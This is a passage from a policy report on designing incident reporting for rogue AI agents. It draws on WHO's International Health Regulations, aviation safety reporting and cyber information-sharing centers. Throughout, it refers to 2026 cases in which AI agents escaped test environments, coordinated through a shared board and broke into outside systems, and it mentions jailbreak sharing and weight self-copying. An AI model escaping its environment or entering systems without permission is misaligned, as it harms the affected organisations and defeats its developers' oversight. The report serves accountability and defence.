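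Disease law suggests a remedy because its reporting requirements vary by disease. Authorities want a phone call about a single case of smallpox but often need only weekly totals for influenza. An AI rule could, for example, require a report within 24 hours when an agent enters an outsider's system and within 72 hours when it escapes its test environment. Companies could report monthly totals of blocked attempts and agent runs. The number of runs would give outside investigators the exposure figure they lack. One report would cover a connected episode, so the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would not have generated 1,200 reports.

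Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The concern is realistic, since California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting.

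Some legal protections for organisations that report incidents already exist. According to act legal, the Commission's form for serious AI incidents specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under NIS2, notifying alone must not increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA goes further and keeps the reports themselves out of court. Australia's review recommended protections modelled on its "limited use" rule, which restricts what the government can do with information that companies share about cyber incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report. Such a policy would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

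Aviation has used this bargain the longest. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA does not regulate aviation, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine systems from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions.

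Removing names from reports would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Companies would need legal protection instead, which could cover the wording of a report and honest mistakes in one filed promptly. To keep companies accountable, it could exclude the underlying facts, deliberate concealment and harm to outsiders, so a company would still have to pay for damage its agent caused.

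Secrecy also limits who can learn from the reports. The public cannot obtain SB 53 reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents. This may help legislators improve the law, but it would not have helped another wiki's moderator know what to look for in June.

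Early reports can also be wrong. A report from OpenAI in early July would probably have repeated its responders' mistake of blaming a single server, and protecting the company from lawsuits would not have corrected that mistake. NIS2's staged deadlines help more, because the first report describes what happened and leaves the cause for later. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since apologised for waiting to finish its investigation before telling Australia and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

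This works only if officials accept incomplete first reports. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who confirmed the report on the wiki, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about their planned measures. That precision is reasonable to expect in a final report, but a company that expects criticism for a vague first report may wait until it knows more. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which does not yet apply, expressly allows an incomplete initial report, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

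Someone other than the company also needs to check the final account. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Such an agency would need the power to choose which time period to examine and to require access to logs. The logs would also have to be intact, so GovAI's recommendation on preserving data may matter as much as any deadline.

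## International alert networks and the International Health Regulations

A national reporting law requires a report to only one government. When an American company's AI agents enter an Australian government system, neither government has to warn a third country whose systems may be next. For disease outbreaks, however, the International Health Regulations require 197 states to tell WHO about events that could threaten other countries. WHO also looks for outbreaks itself, because governments do not always report them promptly.

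### Where WHO hears about outbreaks

The official route runs through a national focal point, an office in each country that WHO can reach at any hour. One unofficial route is ProMED, an internet service that dates from 1994 and now belongs to the International Society for Infectious Diseases. It publishes reports of unusual illness in people, animals and plants, and it accepts anonymous reports, so a doctor can pass on news that a government would rather suppress. The service has struggled to pay for itself. MacKinnon wrote in *Statement on the future of ProMED* that it needed a new business model to keep serving its 20,000 subscribers, and ProMED's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* defends a switch to paid subscriptions as a last resort.

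The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government service that scans the world's news, began in 1997, according to a history by the WHO official Morgan (2025). The network proved fragile. Managers began to require senior approval for its alerts, and the last one before COVID-19 went out in May 2019.

WHO's main tool today is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which dates from 2017. It collects news, social media posts and official web pages, then sorts them by disease, place and language for people to screen. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

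Two national agencies have measured how well EIOS works. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) studied its use at Germany's public health institute over two weeks in July 2023. Staff reported 20 relevant signals, 16 of which they had found by searching 56 sources through EIOS. Searching more than 1,000 sources would have found slightly more signals slightly sooner, but staff would have had to screen 35,546 articles instead of 1,138.

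*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korean staff found 425 events in 99,945 articles over five months. They found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. But WHO checks and assesses events before listing them, so it may have known about some of the eight just as early.

The information these systems find is called "unofficial", which is slightly misleading because much of it originally comes from officials. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* traced 80% of the information to national or local veterinary authorities. Officials often announce an outbreak at home before they notify anyone abroad, and media monitoring picks up the announcement.

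### From a news article to a field team

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) follows an imaginary signal through WHO's process. An analyst using EIOS finds a news article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of a country. The analyst suspects cholera and compares the article with other reports and past data. Cholera is rare in that area, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. WHO's cholera experts agree that the report is worth checking.

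WHO has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, and the analyst asks the local office to verify the story. The next day the office confirms it with the health ministry. The national focal point also notifies WHO and says the outbreak is spreading. The signal is now an "event", and over the next two or three days WHO staff assess the danger to health, the risk of spread and the country's capacity to cope. They post a confidential notice for other governments and, as cases rise, release a public report.

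Very few signals get that far. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) gives the figures for the week of 29 June, and WHO published the same counts for a week in mid-June:

| Step | 15–21 June 2026 | 29 June–5 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | 666,000 | 672,000 |
| Selected for detailed assessment | 36 | 14 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 33 | 13 |
| Escalated for action | 23 | 8 |
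| New events verified | 4 | 2 |

In the later week, one raw signal in 48,000 reached detailed assessment. An event verified one week may have been detected the week before, so the last row is not strictly a subset of the others.

A WHO (2025) slide describes a typical month: 9 million pieces of information retrieved, 60,000 signals scanned, about 1,000 found relevant, 40 events highlighted and 35 new events verified. The slide must define a signal more narrowly than the weekly record does, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined. If the 35 verified events came from the 40 highlighted ones, almost nine in ten highlighted events were real, which suggests that the final stage is accurate.

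When a country needs outside help, WHO can call on the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), a group of more than 310 institutions that lend specialists. It has sent over 3,600 experts to more than 175 emergencies since 2000, according to UTMB's *GOARN Marks 25 Years of Advancing Global Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2025). In April 2025, 29 GOARN experts were working in five operations, including responses to mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and dengue in Cabo Verde (WHO, 2025).

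GOARN contributed to 17 responses between January and mid-October 2025, according to WHO's *世界卫生组织关于突发卫生事件的最新行动* (2025). At a rate of 35 new events a month, WHO would have verified about 330 events in that time, so countries evidently handle most outbreaks without the network. The closest equivalent to a GOARN mission for rogue agents was a visit to OpenAI by three outside investigators in the summer of 2026, under conditions the company set.

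### What the regulations require

The current regulations date from 2005 and took effect in 2007. They cover any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause, whereas the previous regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* quotes the definition of such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

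Annex 2 gives officials four questions for deciding whether to notify WHO:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

An event is notifiable if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. *Global Public Health Security* explains that even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza must be reported without applying this test. Officials must always work through the questions for diseases on the second list in WHO's flow chart, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague and Ebola.

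The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, not within 24 hours of first hearing of it. Under a separate annex, countries are expected to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. During the recent negotiations, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit to the notification article itself (WHO, 2023), but the final text does not include one.

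Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than government notifications, though it must consult the government concerned before acting on them. Under Article 10, a government that receives a request for verification has 24 hours to reply and to provide whatever information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

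WHO's director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency after consulting the affected country, which cannot veto the decision. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general makes the final decision after hearing advice from a committee of experts. Any resulting recommendations are not binding, and the regulations set no penalty for a country that breaks them.

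*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only what was known at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 that were, a sensitivity of 96%, but they also flagged 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of the alarms were correct. The first question, about seriousness, was the weakest, because the investigator's answers matched the experts' verdict only half the time.

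Real officials would probably raise fewer false alarms, because they would not run the test on obviously minor events. Edelstein and colleagues think the false alarms are acceptable in any case, as long as countries send few notifications, because missing a pandemic is far worse than checking a harmless outbreak.

### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations and adopted a much shorter list in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, disrupting societies and threatening to overwhelm health systems. Each country must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, in addition to its focal point. Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO’s International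 Health Regulations* links this change to weak cooperation between ministries and limited access to information systems. The amendments also promote fairer access to medicines and create both a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The 24-hour deadline stayed the same, and member states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an emergency.

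Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have objected for political reasons, mainly sovereignty. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, according to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

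The United States had already given formal notice that January that it would leave WHO, and was due to leave a year later, as Ahmad reported in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (2025). Argentina announced its exit in February 2025. In October 2026, 153 countries voted for a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026).

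### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

SARS, a respiratory disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. GPHIN detected news of unusual influenza there that month, and on 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question about rumours of an epidemic. China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. The delay did not break the International Health Regulations, which then covered only three other diseases. China also understated the outbreak in Beijing until 20 April, when the city's official count rose from 37 to 339. SARS killed more than 700 people worldwide and led governments to write the 2005 regulations.

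COVID-19 was the hardest test of those regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and EIOS picked up a ProMED report about the same patients. WHO therefore first learned of the outbreak from public sources rather than from a notification. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. The monitoring systems detected the outbreak within days of doctors recognising the cluster, but later steps took longer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, and WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January.

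An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the alert system was too slow. It proposed letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments adopted neither proposal. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that traditional systems often delay an alert until official channels have verified the event, and suggest issuing graded alerts in the meantime.

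In November 2021, South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November, as the regulations require. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the EU and the United States soon imposed restrictions too, although WHO had advised against such bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

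Outsiders can assess these famous cases because journalists and official inquiries reconstructed them, but routine compliance is much harder to measure. In *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, Talwar and Kirk (2026) examined 967 events and found that the records did not show when each event began or which ones Australia had passed on to WHO. They could not check Australia against WHO's "7-1-7" target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to begin a response.

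Three of the six agent incidents of 2026 met the seven-day detection target, if noticing an incident counts as detection even when nobody knew AI was involved. The Medicare breach missed the target, taking up to 84 days to detect.

### Why a government might stay silent

South Africa's experience shows what a government can lose by reporting. India lost about $2 billion by common estimates when other countries cut travel and trade over an outbreak of plague in Surat in 1994. A simple model shows how the incentives work. Let B be the cost of the bans that follow a report, H the value of the help that the country receives, q the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and R the extra cost of being caught hiding it. Reporting costs B − H, and silence costs q × (B + R) on average, so reporting is cheaper when

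q > (B − H) ÷ (B + R)

Suppose, for illustration, that bans would cost a country $100 million, the help it gets for reporting is worth $20 million, and being caught hiding an outbreak would add $30 million in losses. Reporting is cheaper than silence only if the chance of discovery exceeds 80 ÷ 130, or about 62%. If other countries agreed to milder restrictions costing $50 million, the threshold would fall to 30 ÷ 80, or about 38%. The model leaves out the harm from the outbreak itself, which grows while a government waits and makes silence worse, though a government may still gamble that a small outbreak will die out.

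The regulations are designed to change several of these terms. WHO's *International health regulations* page describes provisions meant to stop other countries from imposing arbitrary travel or trade embargoes. Preventing these embargoes would lower B. Countries that go further than WHO recommends have to justify their measures, but WHO cannot overrule them. The 2024 amendments added only a mediating role for the director-general. Offers of expert help raise H. ProMED and EIOS raise q, which may be the most effective change because no government has to agree to it.

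A country with a large AI industry would face a similar choice. Reporting an escape by a domestic company's agents could lead other governments to restrict that company's products. The volunteers who searched public logs in September 2026 made such an escape more likely to be discovered, much as ProMED does for outbreaks.

### The four questions applied to rogue agents

The table illustrates how Annex 2 could be adapted to rogue agents. It applies the adapted questions to the breach of the Australian Medicare portal and to a separate, apparently unsuccessful attempt to hack an Australian government health agency.

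| Adapted question | Medicare portal | Failed attempt on the health agency |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent caused serious harm to people, services or confidential data, or could it soon do so? | Doubtful: it reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign of access to patients' records | No |
| Is the behaviour new, or did the agent get past a safeguard that people relied on? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the same agents, or similar ones, likely to affect systems in more countries? | Yes: OpenAI's agents had also attacked targets elsewhere | Yes |
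| Are other governments likely to restrict the developer's services? | Doubtful | No |

Both events get two yeses, so both would be notifiable, although one of them probably did no damage. The adapted test would therefore be highly sensitive but produce many false alarms, as Edelstein and colleagues found with the original. The third question needs careful wording because almost every online service crosses a border. If it asked whether the event was international, an assistant that books too many gym classes through a foreign server would count. Asking whether more countries are likely to be affected is stricter.

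A short list of events that must always be reported, without first answering the questions, would also help. The Regulations treat a single case of smallpox this way. For AI, a model copying its own weights to computers outside its developer's control would be an obvious candidate.

The 24-hour deadline would have done little to speed up reporting of the Medicare breach, because it binds governments and the Australian government did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it on 10 September. Only a duty on OpenAI could have shortened the company's earlier delay. If officials had assessed the breach on 10 September, they would have had to notify an international body by 11 September, 12 days before the prime minister announced it. Other countries could have used those days to check their own health portals.

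### One incident in three countries

The health regulations require each country to report events in its own territory, which usually works because a patient is in one place. An AI agent could have a developer in the United States, use servers in Ireland and break into a hospital in Kenya. Each government would hold different evidence. The American authorities could ask the developer what it had authorised, the Irish ones could order the servers' owner to preserve logs or disconnect the machines, and the Kenyan ones could see the damage.

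Article 9 of the health regulations offers a partial model. Under it, governments should tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about risks they find outside their own territory when infected people or contaminated goods cross a border. An equivalent rule for agents could require the first government with good reason to suspect a case to notify the central body, which would then ask the other two governments for verification. Kenya could report a case without proving who built the agent, and all three governments' reports of the same break-in would go into one file.

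A power to demand verification might have helped with the fleet on Tencent's cloud. Volunteers published their suspicions on 4 October, and Tencent acknowledged the agents on 16 October. An international body could have asked the Chinese government about the fleet on 4 October and expected an initial reply on 5 October. China could still have ignored the request or answered late, as it did in January 2020.

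Responsibility for reporting a self-sustaining agent would be harder to assign. Its original developer might have no control over it and no current logs, and its copies could be running in dozens of countries. The duty to report would then have to fall on the governments of the countries where the machines are, which is closer to how the rules for disease already work.

### Possible hosts

Four kinds of organisation could receive such notifications:

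| Host | What it could build on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI security institutes | Government specialists who test advanced models | No power to demand answers, and China is not a member |
| National cyber response teams | Round-the-clock staff and long practice with break-ins across borders | Little knowledge of how developers train and test agents |
| OECD | Shared definitions and an existing incident monitor | No emergency staff, and China is not a member |
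| New treaty body | Could place legal duties on governments, including a duty to verify | Needs the agreement of the states with the most to lose |

The network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It could judge whether an agent's behaviour was new or dangerous, but governments created it for research and testing, not emergencies. Cyber response teams are better at emergencies, and hundreds of them already cooperate through an association called FIRST. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents. A victim is likely to call one of these teams, since several of the 2026 incidents first looked like spam or ordinary hacking.

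In February 2025, the OECD published a common format for describing AI incidents. It would make reports from different countries comparable, but it does not oblige anyone to send them. The OECD's monitor also contains duplicate entries for the German wiki, a sign that much work would remain before the organisation could issue reliable alerts.

Governments can agree on a treaty quickly after a disaster, even though a treaty body sounds like the slowest option. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. An agreement on AI would be much less useful without the United States and China, and the American record on health agreements since 2025 suggests that the US government would be hard to persuade.

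Existing proposals for AI are less specific than the health regulations. In a 2024 statement from Venice, a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for an international body to bring them together. The UN's advisory body on AI decided the same year not to recommend an international agency yet, but said states might eventually need one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks grew more serious. Neither proposal includes a test for which events one country must report to another.

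The quickest way to start would be to combine two existing networks. Cyber response teams could receive reports at any hour and pass those about suspected rogue agents to the AI institutes for assessment. The health regulations already require a similar handover, with WHO immediately passing on any notification that falls within the remit of the International Atomic Energy Agency to that agency.

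### Whether direct contact is enough

A sceptic could reply that this is unnecessary. Only a few companies build the most capable agents, and most of them are in the United States or China. A government that suspects one of these companies can call it or its home government directly, and a private call is less likely to provoke a ban than a notice to 196 other countries. The Medicare case supports this view, because OpenAI knew whom to contact in Australia but waited. An international office would not have removed the main cause of the delay.

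The usual argument for a central body is that direct channels between countries multiply quickly. During a hantavirus outbreak in 2026 with only 13 cases, health authorities followed up more than 650 contacts in 33 countries, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026). Linking every pair of those countries would take 528 channels, while linking each to a central body would take 33. The argument is weaker for AI. If two countries had all the major developers, each would need a channel to the other and to the remaining 195 states. That makes 391 channels, about twice as many as a central body would need.

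A more serious limitation of direct contact is that someone has to know whom to call. The RubyGems staff and the German wiki's moderator did not know they were dealing with AI agents, so neither had any reason to contact OpenAI or the American government. A central office could have compared their reports if both had told their national teams and those teams had passed the reports on. When the developer is already known, a direct call is probably enough.

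## Information sharing and analysis centers

Companies in the same sector already share data on cyber threats through membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. The US government called for such centers in 1998, and banks opened the first, now known as FS-ISAC, the following year. Hospitals, retailers, power companies and local governments later set up their own.

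### From one bank to the others

Most ISACs are nonprofits that charge members a fee, often based on their size. Staff check that applicants belong to the sector, since a criminal who joined could learn which attacks the members had noticed. Members agree to keep what they receive confidential. The center's own analysts, who don't work for any of the competing firms, handle the reports.

In a hypothetical case, a warning might travel from one bank to the rest like this:

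1. Employees at a bank receive a fake invoice by email. Opening it installs a program that contacts an unfamiliar server.
2. The bank's security team sends the center the server's address, the file's fingerprint and a short description, and chooses to leave the bank's name off.
3. An analyst removes any details that would give the bank away and finds that two other members have reported the same server.
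4. The center alerts every member and supplies the address in a form that their security software can read and block.
5. Another bank searches its logs and discovers that one of its computers contacted the server the day before. It disconnects the machine and tells the center what the program did next, and the analyst updates the alert.

The bank that submits the report also decides how far it may travel. It uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the association of cyber response teams:

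| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need it |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

If the bank chose AMBER, other members could act on its information but not pass it to hospitals. To warn the hospitals' center, the analyst would have to ask the bank to relax the label to GREEN. The labels have no legal force of their own, but a member that ignored them would soon stop receiving sensitive information.

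### Why rivals share, and why many only receive

Banks compete for customers, but a bank gains little from being the only one that knows a criminal's server address. Criminals who attack one bank usually try others, and a member that helps today may need help later. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that in 2012, Iran-linked hackers flooded US banks' websites with traffic and mistakenly knocked out a small Midwestern bank that had the same name as a large institution. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart.

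Sharing still takes up the sender's time. Suppose writing a report takes $200 of an analyst's time and saves each of the other 99 members $50. The other members save $4,950 in total, but the sender gets nothing from its own report. Each member therefore has a reason to read the alerts and let others write them. Small members may have nobody watching for attacks and so nothing to send. A company's lawyers may also fear that a report will reveal a breach to customers or regulators.

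Anonymity removes some of that fear, but it can also reduce sharing. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's center, recalled that in the early days of FS-ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names on reports, which discouraged others from contributing. Once members could see who was sharing, she said, they shared more.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public evidence on participation comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the US Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016. It lets participants' computers exchange indicators of compromise, the technical traces that suggest an intrusion. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, took over the service in 2018. Most participants received indicators but did not send any. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending data.

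In 2020 the department's inspector general found that participation in the service and the volume of information had grown, but that the quality of the information had improved little, partly because so few participants contributed. In September 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared had fallen by 93%. A main cause was that one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

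These figures measure activity, so a fall in volume could be harmless if the lost indicators were stale. But they show how much an exchange can depend on a single contributor. An exchange for sharing information about rogue agents would have the same weakness, because only a few companies run the most capable AI agents.

Most of the evidence that ISACs are valuable comes from people who run them or belong to them. Some of those people worry that automation could cause the same quality problem that AIS had. Pam Lindemoen of the retail sector's center warned in March 2026 that faster, AI-written alerts might turn into noise, and that members would then stop trusting the center. She also feared that AI analysis would break the chain of custody, the record of where threat data came from and who has handled it.

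### Legal protection and its expiry dates

American companies share threat data under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects them from lawsuits over sharing indicators with one another or the government, and it lets competitors share them without breaking antitrust law. It also exempts what companies give the government from public records requests and restricts regulators' use of it. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

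The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it about six weeks later and has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

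A long renewal has support in both parties, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although some organisations may have put off starting to share. His observation is weak evidence that the protections are unnecessary, because they were in force for most of the period. Security companies share threat data as part of their business, so a hospital or an AI developer might be more easily deterred from sharing.

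Federal funding has shrunk too. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the Multi-State ISAC for state and local governments, and that September it ended their funding agreement. The Multi-State ISAC used to offer free services but has charged for membership since 23 June 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A fee is most likely to drive out governments with small security staffs, which most need warnings from others.

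### The proposed AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said then that agencies were circulating a draft memo and that he knew of no launch date. He explained that the government did not want to duplicate private groups' work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, so the name does not always refer to the federal project.

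The government has since launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the order closely resembles the AI-ISAC proposal. But the clearinghouse's main purpose is to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. It could help fix a flaw that an agent had exploited, but it would be poorly suited to handling reports that the agent had ignored its restrictions. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns that the clearinghouse's protections may also be temporary, because they come from the 2015 act.

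AI companies can also report directly to CISA. The agency's voluntary AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025 after two exercises with industry, lists the details to send about an incident or vulnerability and explains how CISA will handle them. CISA's role in AI policy has since become less clear, as the agency was absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

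### The case for using existing centers

IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, thinks a new center for AI is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Existing centers look at all the threats to their members together and can advise which matter most. They already have trusted channels to the government and exchange information across sectors through the National Council of ISACs. If the government knows of an AI threat, nothing prevents it from telling these centers today.

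IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument works well for criminals who use AI. A bank attacked by Skynet, the criminal agent that hijacked other people's AI models, would need much the same help from FS-ISAC as one attacked by a person. Existing centers could also serve many victims of rogue agents. To Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents were outside attackers that left technical traces other companies could search for.

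The argument is weaker for agents that cross sectors, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Each sector's center would have seen at most a fragment of the activity, and the German wiki's moderator probably belonged to none. The National Council could have combined the fragments only if each center had thought its own worth passing on. These gaps are a good reason to have one place that collects reports of suspected agent activity from every sector, though it could be a desk at the National Council instead of a new organisation.

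### Sharing between AI developers

Developers already have a private channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, flaws in them and dangerous new abilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists models' ability to act autonomously among the subjects covered. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many members contribute and how many only receive.

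Such a channel could spread a warning that agents under test had learned to pass messages through a shared server. Rivals would have a reason to listen, since Anthropic's models also attacked real targets during tests. But the warning would reach other developers, not the victims. In February 2026, the forum planned to include more AI companies and build channels to governments, but neither change would bring in victims like the RubyGems staff.

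### Reporting one's own agent

ISACs pool data about outside attackers, whereas a developer that reports a rogue agent describes a failure of its own product. The developer faces the same legal risk as it would under a mandatory reporting law, and its report may also help competitors.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would have to report when their own AI systems entered someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after the operator suspected a problem. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

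A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.

SAFE would also collect different information than most cyber exchanges do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had. Other developers would learn little from an indicator such as a server address about why their own agents might do the same. They would learn more from the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, which SAFE members would have to preserve.

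Some features of ISACs and SAFE would make it easier for a developer to report on itself, while others would help much less:

| Feature | Effect when a developer reports its own agent |
|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Strong: the developer can share a lesson before any outsider has a claim against it |
| Preserved logs | Strong for investigators, but the logs could also become evidence in court |
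| Neutral management | Moderate: no competitor controls the findings, but nobody has to join |
| Traffic Light Protocol | Moderate: it limits who sees the report, but a strict label could keep a warning from victims outside the exchange |
| Anonymous submission | Weak: there are so few developers that the details would often identify the sender |
| Protection under the 2015 act | Weak: it covers the sharing, not the damage that the agent did |

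Even the protection for sharing may have gaps. The 2015 act covers "cyber threat indicators", which probably include a description of how an agent broke into a server, but it is less clear that they include a transcript of the agent's reasoning. Daniel told Roll Call that the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them. SAFE offers no safe harbor of its own. Its backers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing, which developed mostly among victims of attacks.

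The proposal's larger problem is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined when the draft came out, although Hugging Face helped write it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Without them, SAFE could still learn from the many companies that deploy agents, but it would have missed the internal tests behind most of the known escapes of 2026.

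## Standard formats for threat data

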